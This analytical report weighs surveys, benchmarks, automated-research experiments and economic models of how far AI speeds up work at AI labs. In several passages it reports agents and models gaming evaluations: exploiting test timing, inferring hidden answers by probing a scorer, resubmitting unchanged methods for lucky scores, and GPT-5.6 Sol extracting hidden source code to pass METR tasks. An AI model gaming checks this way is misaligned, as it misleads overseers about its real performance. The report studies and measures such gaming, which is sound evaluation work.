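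| Respondents | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| 2 | It could see their public work and was confident they had overstated the gain in value |
| 2 | It was somewhat suspicious, because their descriptions didn't fit its sense of what agents can do |
| 1 | Agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work, but this was probably a gain in speed or quantity rather than value |
| 2 | It had too little information to judge |

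None of the seven cases clearly supported a tenfold gain in value. The typical respondent may have exaggerated less, because picking out the largest answers also picks out the largest errors. The size of the top few answers also has little effect on medians.

METR's employees reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they knew about its earlier findings on overestimation. They may also have corrected too far, or do work in which AI is less useful. Response rates could also explain the difference. Employees were much more likely to respond than the people METR emailed, so their answers should include more from people who get little from AI.

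The threefold speed gain that METR's respondents reported is the fairest comparison with Anthropic's fourfold figure, since Anthropic asked about output rather than value. The remaining difference isn't surprising, because Anthropic's researchers were using a newer and stronger model and are probably more practised with agents than the academics who made up over a third of METR's sample. If the Anthropic researchers' gain in value is smaller than their gain in output by about the same proportion as in METR's survey, it would be between 1.9 and 2.7 times. That calculation is crude, but it shows that the gain in value could be well below fourfold even if the researchers judged their speed correctly.

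### Speed gain and value gain in one working week

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on experiments. AI doesn't speed up the experiments, but it lets her build an interactive dashboard for her data in 4 hours. Building it by hand would have taken her 120 hours, so she would never have done it. With AI, she spends 36 hours on experiments and 4 on the dashboard.

A survey might ask a researcher how long her week's work would have taken without AI. If she worked forty hours and the truthful answer is 156, her speedup is 3.9. METR gives an example with the same arithmetic, about an academic who builds a small website. The survey might instead ask about the work she would have done without AI. If that was forty hours of experiments, which still take forty hours with AI, she can just as truthfully report a speedup of 1.0.

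Her value gain depends on what the dashboard is worth to the project. Say it is as useful as eight hours of experiments.

| Question | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the work she did this week take? | 156 hours | 40 hours | 3.9 times |
| How long does the work she would have done anyway take? | 40 hours | 40 hours | 1.0 times |
| How much is her week worth, in hours of experiments? | 40 | 44 | 1.1 times |

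We can narrow down the value gain without knowing exactly what the dashboard is worth. She chose to spend four hours on it, so she presumably thought it was worth at least four hours of experiments. She would not have spent 120 hours, so it was worth less than 120 hours of experiments. As long as she chooses well and an hour of experiments is always worth about the same, her value gain lies between the two speed gains.

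In practice AI would also speed up some of the experiments. If it made them 1.5 times as fast, her 36 hours would produce what takes 54 hours without AI, and the value gain would be 1.55 times. If she answered accurately, she would then say her week's work would have taken 174 hours without AI, a speed gain of 4.35 times. The dashboard accounts for most of the speed gain but only a small part of the value gain.

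METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be thinking about the work they actually did (the first row). Anthropic's March 2026 wording suggests the second row, though a busy person answering on Slack may well have had the first in mind.

Asking researchers about speed can also miss some of the value AI adds. An agent may let a researcher run a test that she lacks the skills to write, so it makes little sense to ask how many hours it would have taken her. The tasks AI makes possible can be worth more than the ones they replace. METR still expects speed gains to exceed value gains in general, and its respondents' median answers fit that expectation.

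METR had expected a bigger gap between speed and value than it found. Perhaps people spend less time on low-value extra tasks than it feared. Or value may be so hard to judge that people start from how much faster they feel and subtract a little. Their value estimates would then share the errors in their speed estimates.

### Errors in both directions

Several of the likely errors make self-reports too high. Enthusiasts are more likely to answer, staff know who will read their answers, and people count work that hardly mattered. METR also thinks its respondents might have given lower numbers if they had thought for longer.

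Surveys of AI's effect on productivity have generally found larger gains than experiments have. Part of the difference may reflect better models rather than exaggeration, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. METR knows of only one study that compared self-reported and measured gains for the same people and outcome, its own 2025 trial of 16 developers. We therefore have good evidence that people can overestimate their gains, but very little about how much they do with current tools.

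Other errors make the answers understate a lab's speedup. A survey about individuals leaves out research that agents do on their own. It may also leave out changes in how the organisation works, such as researchers taking technical questions to an agent instead of a colleague, which saves the colleague time. METR's respondents are also a poor guide to the most a lab could gain, because lab researchers can use unreleased models and often run far more agents.

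In surveys of staff at a company that sells the tool, the errors that inflate the answers are probably the larger ones.

### Whether the rise is more reliable than the level

Self-reports can show the correct growth in speedup between years even if every estimate is too high, as long as people always exaggerate by the same factor. For example, someone who reports a 2x speedup when the true figure is 1x, and later reports 4x when it is 2x, has correctly reported a doubling.

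METR's figures of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026 are easier to compare because the same people answered the same question. Even so, the rise is consistent with very different true gains in 2026. Suppose AI made no difference to these people in March 2025, so they exaggerated by a factor of 1.3. If they exaggerated equally a year later, the true gain in 2026 was about 1.5 times. If the gain had become large enough for them to judge correctly, it was 2 times. If running several agents at once made them feel twice as productive as they were, there was no gain.

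Respondents also gave both answers in one sitting, and people who know that models improved during the year will tend to give a lower number for the past, whether or not they remember their work at the time. The recalled figure of 1.3 does match the speedup that developers in METR's 2025 trial expected from AI when they took part, but the trial measured a slowdown.

The direction of the trend is still credible, partly because agents succeeded at far more of the labs' own tasks in 2026 than in 2025. Changes in sampling and exaggeration would also have to be very large to explain the whole increase in Anthropic's answers from 1.5 to about 4. The size of the increase is much less certain.

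Respondents expected their value gain to grow by a quarter in the year to March 2027, after growing by about half in the year before. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether they report the gain they predicted. A large difference would show how unstable the answers are, but a match would not prove them right, since people can remember a forecast and repeat it.

### Asking managers

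METR advises AI companies that run such surveys to define carefully what they are measuring, preferably as value, and to ask enough people. It also suggests asking managers or staff who study productivity, rather than relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. Managers see which projects finished and whether they mattered, and may have to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on agents or salaries. They are less likely to assume that work was productive because it felt easy.

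Managers can also misjudge the speedup. They may not know how long a task would take today without AI, and those who argued for a large AI budget have an incentive to believe it was worthwhile. Comparing managers' estimates with their teams' would at least show whether the two groups disagree.

The median respondent in METR's survey would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and some people offered more than they earn. Employers should also be willing to pay more than their employees would, because employees don't receive most of the value they create.

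METR suggests asking employers the question instead, and taking away some respondents' AI access for a month so that their answers have consequences. A manager who says that AI doubles her team's value would then have to name a price for losing it, knowing that her team might actually lose access at that price.

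## Tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

A test fixes the task and the scoring, so a lab can give the same problem to last year's model, this year's model and a human expert. Staff surveys and agents' logs are poor for comparing models because people give models different work as they improve. Tests do require someone to define success beforehand, which is easier for some parts of research than for others.

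The simplest tests use tasks with a known answer. In CORE-Bench, a public test, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems managed this about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Original research has no known answer to check against, so most tests of it use a number that the model tries to improve.

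### Making training code faster

Anthropic runs one such test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

| Model | Average speedup | Time for a run that first took 100 minutes |
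|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 3 times | 33 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 times | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 times | 2.9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 52 times | 1.9 minutes |

A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Someone with a month might get much further, so this comparison does not show that Mythos Preview is thirteen times as good as a person.

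Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a lab's engineers have already made their training code 26 times faster than a careless first version, a model that can reach 52 times would halve the remaining time. If they had already reached 50 times, the model would save them almost no time. The multiple also makes late gains look large. If the original run took 100 minutes, going from 34 to 52 times saves only about one more minute.

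The comparison between models is more useful. In under a year, the models went from achieving slightly less than a person does in a day to achieving far more. Progress on the other tasks in Anthropic's test suite was less smooth. On a task to speed up low-level chip code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup, less than the 252-fold speedup of the older Opus 4.5, before Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. Mythos Preview beats the best human results on every task in the suite.

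Models can also raise a score in ways the designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the system card, lists an exploit of the training-code test's timing. In an independent test, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to beat the best known solution to a small image-recognition task, where fewer easy improvements remain. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out ahead both at the task and at gaming it.

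Outsiders may find it hard to measure what Anthropic's newest models can do for AI research. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes the company's statement that it limits Fable 5's effectiveness on frontier model development without showing users when it does. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had some prompts refused or passed to a weaker model. A low score on an outside test may therefore reflect these limits rather than the model's ability.

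### A research problem with a single score

Speeding up code is engineering. Anthropic has also tested agents on an open problem in AI safety called weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a weak model can teach a stronger one to perform better than its teacher. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

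share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the best possible score is 80, and the student scores 75, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked with two small open models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap, which cost about $18,000 in compute and model use. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and recovered 0.23.

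The setup of the comparison favours the agents. The two researchers tuned four published methods rather than inventing new ones, and the agents received that work as a starting point. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on it, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server and keep whatever happened to do well on the test data.

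The agents also took shortcuts. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The code and data are public, so others can check the remaining methods.

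Results on other tasks and models are a better test of those methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline for coding. The next best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered only 0.78 of the gap. The researchers suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences caused the failure. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents worked with.

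People built the scoring and chose the problem, partly because it suits automation. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the "true question" was when machines would be able to propose research directions effectively themselves.

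### Repairing ten kinds of bad behaviour

A later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more success with transfer. It targeted ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or carrying out a disguised harmful request. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

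For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence of useful research than the weak-to-strong result, although the larger models were still far smaller than a frontier model.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't run their ideas and revise them, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure.

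The number of attempts also inflates the agents' best score, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose every method is equally good and chance moves each score by about 2 points either way. The best of 150 agent attempts will then look about 5 points better than it is, while the best of four human ideas will look only about 2 points better. Some agents seem to have exploited this effect. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

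Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But every run began with a survey of published research, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. On the problem of models agreeing with false beliefs, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on the same published approach.

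The project also included a small trial of AI improving a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, using only training data it created itself. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65 per cent on an audit of the model's behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

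The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's full training has to prevent many problems besides these ten, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The trial shows that an agent can do a piece of work that a lab needs for a real model, but not how much staff time this would save.

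### Choosing the next step

In all these projects the agents could try something, see a score and try again. Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to do next without a score. Anthropic tested how well models make such decisions, using records of its researchers working with Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea.

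| Moments | Model | Judge preferred the model's step |
|---|---|---|
| 129 where the researcher took a detour | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51% |
| 129 where the researcher took a detour | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% |
| 127 where the researcher chose well | Several models | About 20% |

The researcher had made a poor choice at every moment behind the 64 per cent figure, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If the 64 and 20 per cent figures held in general, the model's suggestion would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were detours. The judge's hindsight probably widens the gap between the two figures, because it covers the fact that the researcher's step failed in one set and worked in the other, but not where the model's suggestion would have led.

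The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because both models were tested on the same 129 moments, but with so few moments the size of the rise is uncertain. A model could also be useful well before it beats researchers on average, because they can ignore its bad suggestions. The time saved depends on whether researchers can recognise a good suggestion before pursuing the detour, which Anthropic's test doesn't measure.

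### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), an independent group, tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's data have changed in ways that make it unreliable. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to produce a paper. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

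Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

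The agents also began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' early approaches. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and wrote papers about the failure. One agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. One reviewer called it "highly non-scientific" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

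AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms before the agents finished. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset but made many of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. The reviewers are also co-authors of the study, and the paper discloses that some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The study has no human comparison. The original authors worked on their papers for months, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced something unpublishable, but probably wouldn't have stopped early with most of the budget left.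 The team has released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's logs, so readers can judge the work themselves.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern, because an agent could do clearly specified tasks and still fail at a project that mostly involves deciding what to test.

### METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

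| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these numbers robust. Its test suite also has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

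METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. This inference is reasonable but indirect, and outsiders can't check the scores. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

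Full automation is a very demanding standard. METR's conclusion would remain true even if a model doubled a lab's pace while people still chose every project.

### How much progress depends on judgement

Success on a scored task shows that AI could speed up that kind of step. A lab's progress speeds up only if the lab also uses AI for such steps, the results work on its real models, and those steps were limiting its progress. None of these tests measures all three conditions. Chen and colleagues' trial on Opus 4.8 comes closest to testing whether results work on real models, but Anthropic didn't report releasing a model any sooner because of it.

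Anthropic responds to doubts about its models' judgement by arguing that most progress is incremental work. It adds that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each person could direct far more work than before. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined measure.

But incremental work needs judgement too. When a method works less well than expected at a larger scale, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the experiment may have been too small to show an effect. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to diagnose such problems, and doing better didn't require a revolutionary idea. Anthropic's reply is most convincing when it is obvious that a fix has worked, such as when a training job stops crashing.

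Wen and colleagues suggest instead that agents may not need good taste if they can try enough different ideas. This works when each trial takes little time and compute. In Chen and colleagues' project, 150 half-hour attempts took about 75 hours on a single chip. If testing an idea took a week on a thousand chips, one attempt would use 168,000 chip-hours, and no lab would run 150 of them to avoid choosing among ideas. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only in long runs, and propose training models to predict which experiments will work.

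Trying many ideas also requires a way to recognise the good ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers never accepted the agents' bad papers during self-review. This is somewhat encouraging, but the reviewers had no good papers to review and might have rejected those too.

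Choosing which problem to work on remains the least tested part of research. Anthropic picked the training code and the weak-to-strong problem, Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had benchmarks, and even Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a question that experts had found worth months of work. Labs could test this choice with their own records by showing a model the experiments that staff proposed last year, without the results, and asking it to rank which ones most deserved the compute. They could then compare its ranking with the researchers' choices and the experiments' results.

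## Economic models that turn more code into faster research

Code records, trials and tests mostly measure AI's effect on coding or on single research tasks. Researchers use economic models to estimate from these measurements how the pace of a whole lab changes. The results depend heavily on how far plenty of one input, such as code, can make up for a shortage of another, such as judgement or computing time, and nobody has measured this well.

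### Faster coding and more code

Amdahl's law is the simplest of these models. If a share *p* of someone's working time goes on coding, and AI makes the coding *s* times as fast, then for the whole job

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a researcher spends half her time on coding and AI makes her eight times as fast at it. Work that used to take 40 hours now takes 2.5 hours of coding and 20 hours of other tasks, so she works 1.78 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, she would still need 20 hours for the other tasks, so she could at best double her speed.

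Anthropic's eightfold figure measures how much code engineers merge rather than how fast they write it. Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher does the same mix of work as before, only faster, so she would produce 1.78 times as much of everything, including code. Even infinitely fast coding would only double her code, so an eightfold rise can't happen under those assumptions. If Anthropic's staff used to spend about half their time coding, they must now be producing far more code for every experiment they design or result they interpret. An economic model has to estimate the value of that extra code.

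### What eight times the code is worth

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made such an estimate in a July 2026 note. He used production functions, the formulas with which economists calculate total output from the amount of each input. The most common one, called Cobb-Douglas, gives research output as

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa set β at a half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumed that AI helps with nothing except coding. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the output. Each doubling of code adds about 41 per cent, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

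Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. A more general formula allows any elasticity, written σ:

*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here *U* is researcher uplift and *g* is the coding speedup. At σ = 0, when research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, this formula is Amdahl's law. Anthropic published the rise in code, *M*, rather than *g*, but if researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, the quantities are linked by

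*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

Setting *M* to 8 gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speedup needed | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes across these rows, even though the work weeks behind them differ greatly. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so a researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week now codes for about 7 and gains 13 hours for everything else. To produce eight times as much code in that time, she has to code 23 times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so she codes for 33 hours and needs to be only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same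 amount. People would have produced more than eight times as much code if coding were both very fast and very valuable, and less than that if it were neither.

Part of this stability is a coincidence. Near σ = 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln *U* ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when *M* is *e*², about 7.39. Anthropic's 8 is very close to that, so raising the elasticity by one changes uplift by only about 2 per cent. With the 45-fold rise in Anthropic's share filing, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at an elasticity of 1, and 12.2 at an elasticity of 2. So even if the 45 counts the same thing as the 8, it is much less informative about how productive researchers have become.

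The result is far more sensitive to β, which Kwa held fixed for simplicity, though he said he was quite unsure of it. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, which is Narayanan's guess for the execution part of software work, eight times the code gives an uplift of 2. If they spent 70 per cent, the uplift is 4.3.

Kwa also treats the 8 as an average over all contributors, but the same average gives less uplift when the gains are uneven. Suppose half of the staff produce 15 times as much code and the other half produce no more than before. The average is still 8, but the average uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.4, because each extra line adds less for people who already produce a lot.

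Kwa also uses the table to reject low elasticities. He finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers code more than 23 times as fast, or that they spend less than 17 per cent of their time coding, so he puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for developers on GitHub. In Kwa's model, that value would mean Anthropic's staff code about 270 times as fast and spend 1.5 per cent of their time coding. Perhaps research at a lab differs from publishing software, or perhaps staff produce more code than would be best for research. It's also unclear what "time spent coding" means for someone whose agents write the code. If it includes writing instructions and checking the results, Anthropic could measure it with a simple time-use survey, which would considerably narrow the range of elasticities.

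### High-stakes and low-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than changing the code that controls a large training run. Kwa's second model therefore separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. It applies the full AI speedup to low-stakes code but only the cube root of that speedup to high-stakes code, so if AI makes people 27 times as fast at low-stakes code, it makes them 3 times as fast at high-stakes code. Kwa assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, because extra plotting scripts can't replace a correct change to the training code.

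If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, an eightfold rise in lines requires speedups of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code. Uplift falls to 2.49. The eightfold figure counts all lines equally, but most of the additional lines are low-stakes, so the rise is worth only about 6.2 times as much code. Uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 as the low-stakes share of coding time goes from 90 down to 30 per cent. Kwa considers anything outside that range implausible.

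### When a line is worth less than it was

Both models assume that a line of code achieves as much as it did before 2025, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95 per cent interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". If it applied to Anthropic, the rise in code after adjusting for the extra lines would be about 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code would put uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

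He doubts that wordiness inflates the eightfold increase in code per person by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and people who use the newer models don't find them much wordier than the older ones. This is a good argument about the later growth, but it doesn't cover the first rise to 2.5, and a factor of two would already bring the Cobb-Douglas result down to 2.

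Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for following long-running agents, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The general formula partly accounts for this, since each extra line adds less than the one before. Kwa also estimates a minimum value by reasoning that a researcher who spends an hour on such a tool should value it at least as much as an hour of writing important code by hand. Most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on this kind of code, so it should be worth at least 4 per cent of the time it would have taken to write without AI.

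The minimum holds only if she chose the tool because it was the best use of her hour. She may have built it because directing agents is fun, or because her company encourages it. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as uplift grows, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a fairly steady factor. Changes in who counts as a contributor could also distort the figures. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors dropped out. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to matter much.

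The figure could also be higher. If AI made the other half of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, one of the 2025 trial's main authors, also finds a twofold uplift plausible, but he objects to inferring so much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, he argues, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be about 1.6. He is also more suspicious than Kwa about which people the average covers. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, but no second person did. Kwa's results follow from his formulas, so the dispute is about the inputs. Someone at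 Anthropic could settle most of it by reading a few hundred merged changes from 2024 and 2026 and judging what each was worth.

### From researchers to the whole lab

However fast its researchers work, a lab can't run more experiments than its chips allow. Kwa accounts for this with a formula that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

overall research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

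We hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of AI, so the second factor is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then becomes an overall speedup of 1.77, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 becomes 1.66. Doubling the lab's pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. This conversion lets Kwa reconcile his estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace. Anthropic uses that doubling as one of its safety thresholds.

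Research effort can also grow quickly without help from AI. In Kwa's model, compute triples every year, which multiplies effort by about 1.6. If compute rose eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, effort would be 5.1 times as large, but AI would account for only a factor of two.

The evidence for the exponents is thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a lab spends its money as well as it can, each exponent should equal the share of research spending that goes to that input. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would suggest a labour exponent well below 0.55. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise uses a compute exponent of about two-thirds. Spending shares are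 only a rough guide because they reflect a lab's beliefs about the value of staff and chips, which may be wrong.

Greenblatt's formula also assumes that faster researchers can always partly make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing smaller experiments. If there is a limit to how much they can make up, compute caps the speedup. The last row of this table keeps his weights but lowers the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 1 to 0.5.

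| Assumption | Overall speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 0.55, compute 0.45 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| Labour 1/3, compute 2/3 | 1.41 | 8 |
| Labour 0.55, compute 0.45, elasticity 0.5 | 1.55 | 11 |

In the last row, even infinitely fast researchers would make the lab only 2.2 times as fast. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how labs responded as the prices of staff and chips changed, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. A lab could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra compute or staff. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

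METR's investigation of Anthropic allows a rough check of Kwa's 1.77 figure, starting from benchmark scores. The Indian Express reports that the company's scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI on its own would then have sped Anthropic up by a factor of about 1.7, close to Kwa's figure.

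The match is encouraging, but it can't confirm both the uplift and the exponent. An uplift of 2.7 with Greenblatt's labour exponent gives an overall speedup of 1.7, but so does an uplift of 5 with an exponent of a third. Anthropic's staff told METR in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent, that would make the whole lab nearly four times as fast, so either the staff greatly overestimated the gain or compute matters much more than he assumed. METR puts very little weight on those answers.

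*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, lists other explanations for METR's result, such as a one-time jump, or a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning that inflates scores on certain benchmarks. Still, the finding surprised people who had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded in the spring that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

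### Whether the gain feeds itself

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Recent work such as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is more cautious, allowing that AI systems might keep improving themselves, with important results, without reaching explosive growth. Research tends to get harder as a field advances, so each improvement must speed up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

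Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself when

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

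Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 per cent. The return to research, for example, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. We call the product of the three factors the strength of the loop.

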